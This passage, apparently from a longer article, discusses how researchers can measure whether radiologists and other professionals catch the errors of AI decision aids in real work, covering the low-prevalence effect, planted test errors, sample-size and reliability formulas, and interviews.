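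Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the aid gives a single recommendation and that the person makes a discrete decision, such as whether to order a biopsy. These assumptions fit language models poorly, because the models write long answers that depend on what the user asks, and some adapt to the user's preferences over time. The user and the aid then change together, and two people with the same schedule may get quite different help.

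Another assumption is that colleagues don't influence each other. A radiologist without the program may learn from colleagues which of its alarms to ignore or which signs it detects. Colleagues can also affect each other without talking. If an aid leads some doctors to send more patients to intensive care, fewer beds remain for other doctors' patients.

Researchers can reduce this problem by giving all the staff at a hospital the same schedule, but they then need many hospitals. A five-week double wedge has ten schedules, counting each starting and stopping week separately. If 100 radiologists work in ten hospitals, each schedule gets one hospital, and a difference between two schedules may be a difference between two hospitals.

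The design also assumes that people don't change their behaviour in anticipation of future changes. A radiologist who knows she will lose the program next week may start practising without it. Researchers can keep the dates secret, but ethical rules may require them to tell people that the aid will stop at some point.

These designs also work only if participants accept their assigned schedules. Many of the programmers in METR's second study avoided tasks they might have had to do without AI. If the radiologists who depend most on a program leave the trial when they lose access to it, results from those who remain will understate the loss of skill.

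## Measuring performance inside ongoing work

Randomizing who has an aid, and when, makes a fair comparison possible. Researchers still have to measure how well people decide over months of real work, especially how often they catch the aid's errors. This is difficult because a good aid makes few errors and nobody knows at the time which of its outputs are wrong. The aid, the patients and the staff may also change before the study ends.

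### One error a week

Suppose a program is wrong on 2% of scans and a radiologist reviews 50 scans a week, so she meets about one error a week. Her *catch rate* is the share of the program's errors that she corrects. To estimate a catch rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

errors. For a catch rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 96 errors, or nearly two years of her work. By then her catch rate may well have changed.

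Researchers can get an answer sooner by pooling results from several radiologists. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the group's catch rate from 80% in one month to 60% in a later one, they need about 80 errors in each month. Each radiologist meets about four errors a month, so the study needs about 20 radiologists.

This calculation treats the errors as independent, but one radiologist's results tend to be alike because some radiologists are more careful than others. If those results correlate at 0.1, the researchers need 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3 times as many errors, and therefore 26 radiologists. Following the same people through both months reduces the number needed, because stable differences between them cancel out. Detecting a smaller change, such as a fall from 80% to 70%, takes about 290 errors a month, or more than 70 radiologists, even if the errors are independent.

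A pooled catch rate also can't show whether everyone has become slightly less careful or a few people have stopped checking altogether.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Making errors more frequent, as most laboratory experiments do, is an imperfect remedy because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, and Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a search task. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared on 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared on 10% and 30% when they appeared on 1%.

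Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar pattern among expert radiologists. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists, slowly enough that cancers still made up about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

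The laboratory session also differed from work in that no patient's care depended on it, though if anything this should have made the radiologists less careful. They raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory, compared with 20% at work. That difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that they found more cancers in the laboratory partly because they were more willing to call a case suspicious.

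The low-prevalence effect may apply separately to each kind of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items were different from the common ones, so they may also have been harder to recognise. A program that is wrong on 2% of scans may make any particular kind of error much less often than that.

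In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the AI was wrong on half of the reviews. The low-prevalence effect probably applies to an aid's errors, in which case experiments like this overstate how well people would catch rare ones. But the evidence for the effect comes from people searching images for objects, not checking advice.

A short session may also leave out a cause of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the two conditions. If this is also true of radiologists, a researcher also has to reproduce the long uneventful stretches of their work, which a session of 30 scans can't do.

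People can also appear less vigilant in laboratory experiments than they are at work. Bainbridge relied on experiments in which attention faded after about half an hour. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, looked for this decline in 360 experts' readings of mammograms from more than a million women in England. The experts found cancers at the same rate over 200 consecutive cases, about two hours of work at the median speed, and raised fewer false alarms as they went on. So researchers can't use one standard correction to estimate performance at work from laboratory results.

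### Planting known errors in real work

Airport security also has few real events to measure, because bombs and guns almost never appear in passengers' bags. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a weapon or bomb to the X-ray images of some real bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added it. The software records hits and misses, and under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must take further training.

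Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these planted images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They first examined *reliability*, which is how consistently a score ranks the same people, from 0 to 1. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

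If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, 200 give 0.82. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups but recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person.

| Planted images needed per screener | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Last half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |

The numbers doubled because the average hit rate rose over the four years. When nearly all screeners find nearly all the planted images, their scores no longer separate the best from the rest. In the last half-year, no screener saw as many as 728 planted images. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or just familiar with the images. Each type of machine had a library of about 1,000 images, and the average screener saw more than 1,600 over the study.

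To test whether screeners' scores on planted images reflect how well they detect real threats, the researchers used nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores therefore help to identify better screeners. But screeners found a larger share of planted images than of items in the covert tests, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

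One reason may be that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. After the researchers corrected for how they had chosen the images, 34% showed either a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an implausible scenario. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags. Screeners could learn to look for the flaws instead of the threats.

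A hospital could plant errors in a similar way, attaching a wrong suggestion to a scan whose right answer it already knows. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends planted errors where natural ones are too rare. The cases should be new to the reviewers, independent judges should establish the right answers beforehand, and the score should count false alarms as well as misses.

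False alarms matter because a radiologist could catch every error by rejecting every suggestion. A standard measure of how well someone tells two things apart is

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Catching 50% of errors with 5% false alarms gives a *d*′ of about 1.65, and so does catching 70% with 13% false alarms. A radiologist who moves from 50% to 70% in this way has become more suspicious, but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Some remedies for the low-prevalence effect may do little more than this. Bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets but also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

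Planted errors must not harm patients. Evans and colleagues gave their test mammograms fictitious names and numbers and kept them out of official reports, which they described as challenging. Planting cases this way works for radiologists who read images from a queue, but it would hardly work for a doctor who meets her patients or a judge who hears defendants in person, because they would notice that a case was fictional.

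### When measuring changes the work

Planted cases can improve the performance they are supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for two rare targets, a T and an O, and mixed 50 planted trials into 150 ordinary ones. Students became better at finding a target on ordinary trials if it had also appeared on planted ones. When all the planted targets were Ts, they got no better at finding Os, and vice versa. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target planted more often.

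A hospital that plants only one kind of error could make its radiologists better at catching that kind, and then wrongly conclude that they catch most of the program's errors. Planting many kinds of error reduces this problem, provided someone knows which kinds the program makes.

Feedback can also mislead screeners. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that the suspected threat was not a planted image. They recommend frequent covert tests alongside the planted images, partly to keep screeners expecting real threats.

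An airport can accept some of these changes, since it wants alert screeners and will keep planting images. A researcher who wants to know how people perform without planted errors has to plant few of them, and so gets little data. In the mammography study by Evans and colleagues, each radiologist saw only about seven test cases in nine months, and none reported recognising a test case. The cases were enough to estimate a miss rate for the whole group, but far fewer than the 100 or so images needed to rank individual screeners.

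People may also work differently because they know somebody is watching. Becker and colleagues cite a study by Miyazaki in which video-recording people improved their detection overall, although they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Researchers can reduce this effect by using records the workplace already keeps and by running the study long enough for people to get used to it. They can't remove it completely, because they usually need people's consent. The radiologists in the mammography study had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests.

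### Finding out the right answer

With natural errors, researchers have to establish the right answer themselves, and one way to do that is to wait. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 8,761 women whose cancer was found at screening and 2,046 whose cancer was found through symptoms within the next three years. Without the wait, they would have left out about a fifth of the cancers, including many that the experts had missed. But some of the later cancers were probably not visible at screening, so not all of them reflect mistakes. In a study of an AI program, the vendor may also have replaced the program before the three years are over.

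Waiting for the outcome doesn't help when the decision determines whether anyone learns it, as when a judge detains a defendant or a doctor orders no biopsy. An independent second opinion reveals some of the missing outcomes. In the English breast screening programme, two experts examine each woman's mammograms, so one can find a cancer that the other missed. The second opinion is less useful if both experts see the same wrong suggestion from software, because they may then make the same mistake.

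Researchers can also ask experts to re-review a random sample of cases, including those that everyone considered normal. Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 scans, and the radiologists and the program agree that 9,500 are healthy. Experts re-read a random tenth of these, 950 scans, and find two cancers. The best estimate is 20 missed cancers among the 9,500, but the true number could plausibly be from 2 to about 70. The sample is unbiased, but misses are so rare that a precise estimate would require re-reading most of the scans.

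The experts' judgment also depends on what they know. Evans and colleagues report that estimates of the share of cancers missed at an earlier screening range from 10% to 35% and vary with whether the reviewer knew about the later diagnosis. A reviewer who knows that a cancer appeared later will see early signs more easily. Experts should therefore re-read scans without knowing the outcome, the program's suggestion or the original decision. Even then they can disagree, so a hospital needs several experts for difficult cases.

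### When the program, the cases or the people change

An update can change which errors people catch, even if the program's overall accuracy stays the same. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) compared four commercial face recognition algorithms and found that the rate at which reviewers accepted false matches varied nearly twofold among them. The share of errors people are measured to catch with one version of a program may therefore not hold for the next.

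The simplest precaution is to record the program's version with every decision. Wang and Baiocchi also describe *silent deployment*, in which the program runs on every case and researchers store its advice even when the person doesn't see it. After an update, a hospital could run the old version silently beside the new one and see which suggestions had changed. But each version needs its own estimate of the catch rate. If the vendor updates the program every three months, a radiologist who meets one error a week will see only about 13 errors per version.

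A change in the mix of cases can look like a change in a person's performance. Suppose a radiologist catches 80% of the program's easy errors and 40% of its hard ones. If 80% of the errors are easy in January, her overall catch rate is 72%. If only 40% are easy in June, it is 56%, although she is just as careful as before. Researchers can correct for this by calculating her catch rates for easy and hard errors separately, then averaging them with the same weights in both months. They need to judge difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on whether she caught the error.

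People also leave, change jobs or refuse to work without the aid. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the share of screeners who saw fewer than 20 planted images in a half-year rose from 3.7% to 9.9%. The airport attributed this to more screeners working part-time in other areas or on newer screening systems that the study didn't cover. If the best screeners had moved to the new systems, the scores of those who remained would have been a poor measure of performance across the airport.

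Comparing the early results of people who leave with those of people who stay helps, but people with the same early results can still develop differently. Researchers can at least calculate how much the missing people could change the average. Suppose 20 radiologists begin with an average catch rate of 80%, five leave, and the other 15 average 75% at the end. The final average for all 20 could be anywhere from 56%, if the five would have caught nothing, to 81%, if they would have caught everything, so the researchers can't rule out that the group improved.

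People who refuse to work without the aid are particularly hard to study, as METR found when programmers held back tasks from its study. More of them may agree to a half-hour test on old cases than to a week of real work without the aid, because the test is much less demanding. But it also reveals less about how they would cope if the aid failed during real work.

### What logs, tests, diaries and models contribute

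*Logs* record what people did on every case, including how long they took, what they opened and whether they changed their answer. They are cheap and don't interrupt anyone, but they are easy to misread. In the English screening records, experts spent an average of 74 seconds on the first case after a break and 55 seconds on the 200th. They still found as many cancers, and the share of women they wanted to recall for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. A manager who saw only the times could have mistaken the faster pace for growing carelessness.

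*Repeated unaided tests* show whether people are keeping their own skill, even when their aided results hide a loss. But each test is also practice, so testing people every month may preserve a skill they would otherwise lose. One remedy is to test some randomly chosen people only at the end.

*Short diary surveys* record what people were thinking while they still remember it. Dewis and colleagues interrupted their participants after a quarter of the trials to ask whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. A hospital could ask radiologists after some scans whether they had reached a view before they saw the algorithm's suggestion. If it asked after one scan in ten, a radiologist who meets one error a week would answer about an error only once every ten weeks. The hospital could also ask after every planted error, and after enough ordinary scans that the question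 didn't give the error away. But frequent questions might remind people to form their own view first, which would change the habit the researchers want to measure.

*Multilevel models* separate differences between people from changes within each person. A simple one is

log-odds of catching an error = starting level + monthly change × months + effect of difficulty,

where each radiologist has her own starting level and monthly change. Without separate starting levels, a researcher might mistake the departure of two careful radiologists for a decline in everyone's checking. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, used a model that allowed for differences between radiologists to analyse how results changed within a batch, across 2.9 million readings of mammograms in Norway. With only a few errors per person, the model pulls individual estimates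 toward the group average, so it still can't identify one careless radiologist with any confidence. It also can't make up for people who left because their performance was changing.

### Asking why people agreed

Researchers cannot fully tell from any of these records whether a person had good reason to agree with a suggestion or over-relied on it by not checking. A log might show that a radiologist opened last year's image before she accepted a wrong suggestion, but not what she concluded from the image.

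Researchers therefore have to interview people about particular decisions. They should do it soon afterwards, with the scan on the screen, and before revealing that the advice was wrong. They should also ask about some cases where the advice was right, so that a request for an interview doesn't signal a mistake.

Interviews can also reveal faults in the measurement. Riz à Porta and colleagues began by interviewing nine screeners, four of whom said that planted images were often unrealistic, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Detecting that gun would have counted toward a screener's hit rate.

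People's explanations are not always accurate. Like the pilots who "remembered" cues that had never appeared, a radiologist may sincerely describe a check that she usually makes but skipped this time. Researchers can compare her account with the log and show the scan to several experts without the program's suggestion. If most of them make the same mistake, her agreement with the program is weak evidence of over-reliance. If nearly all of them see a tumour that she missed, the suggestion probably influenced her, and the interview may help show how.
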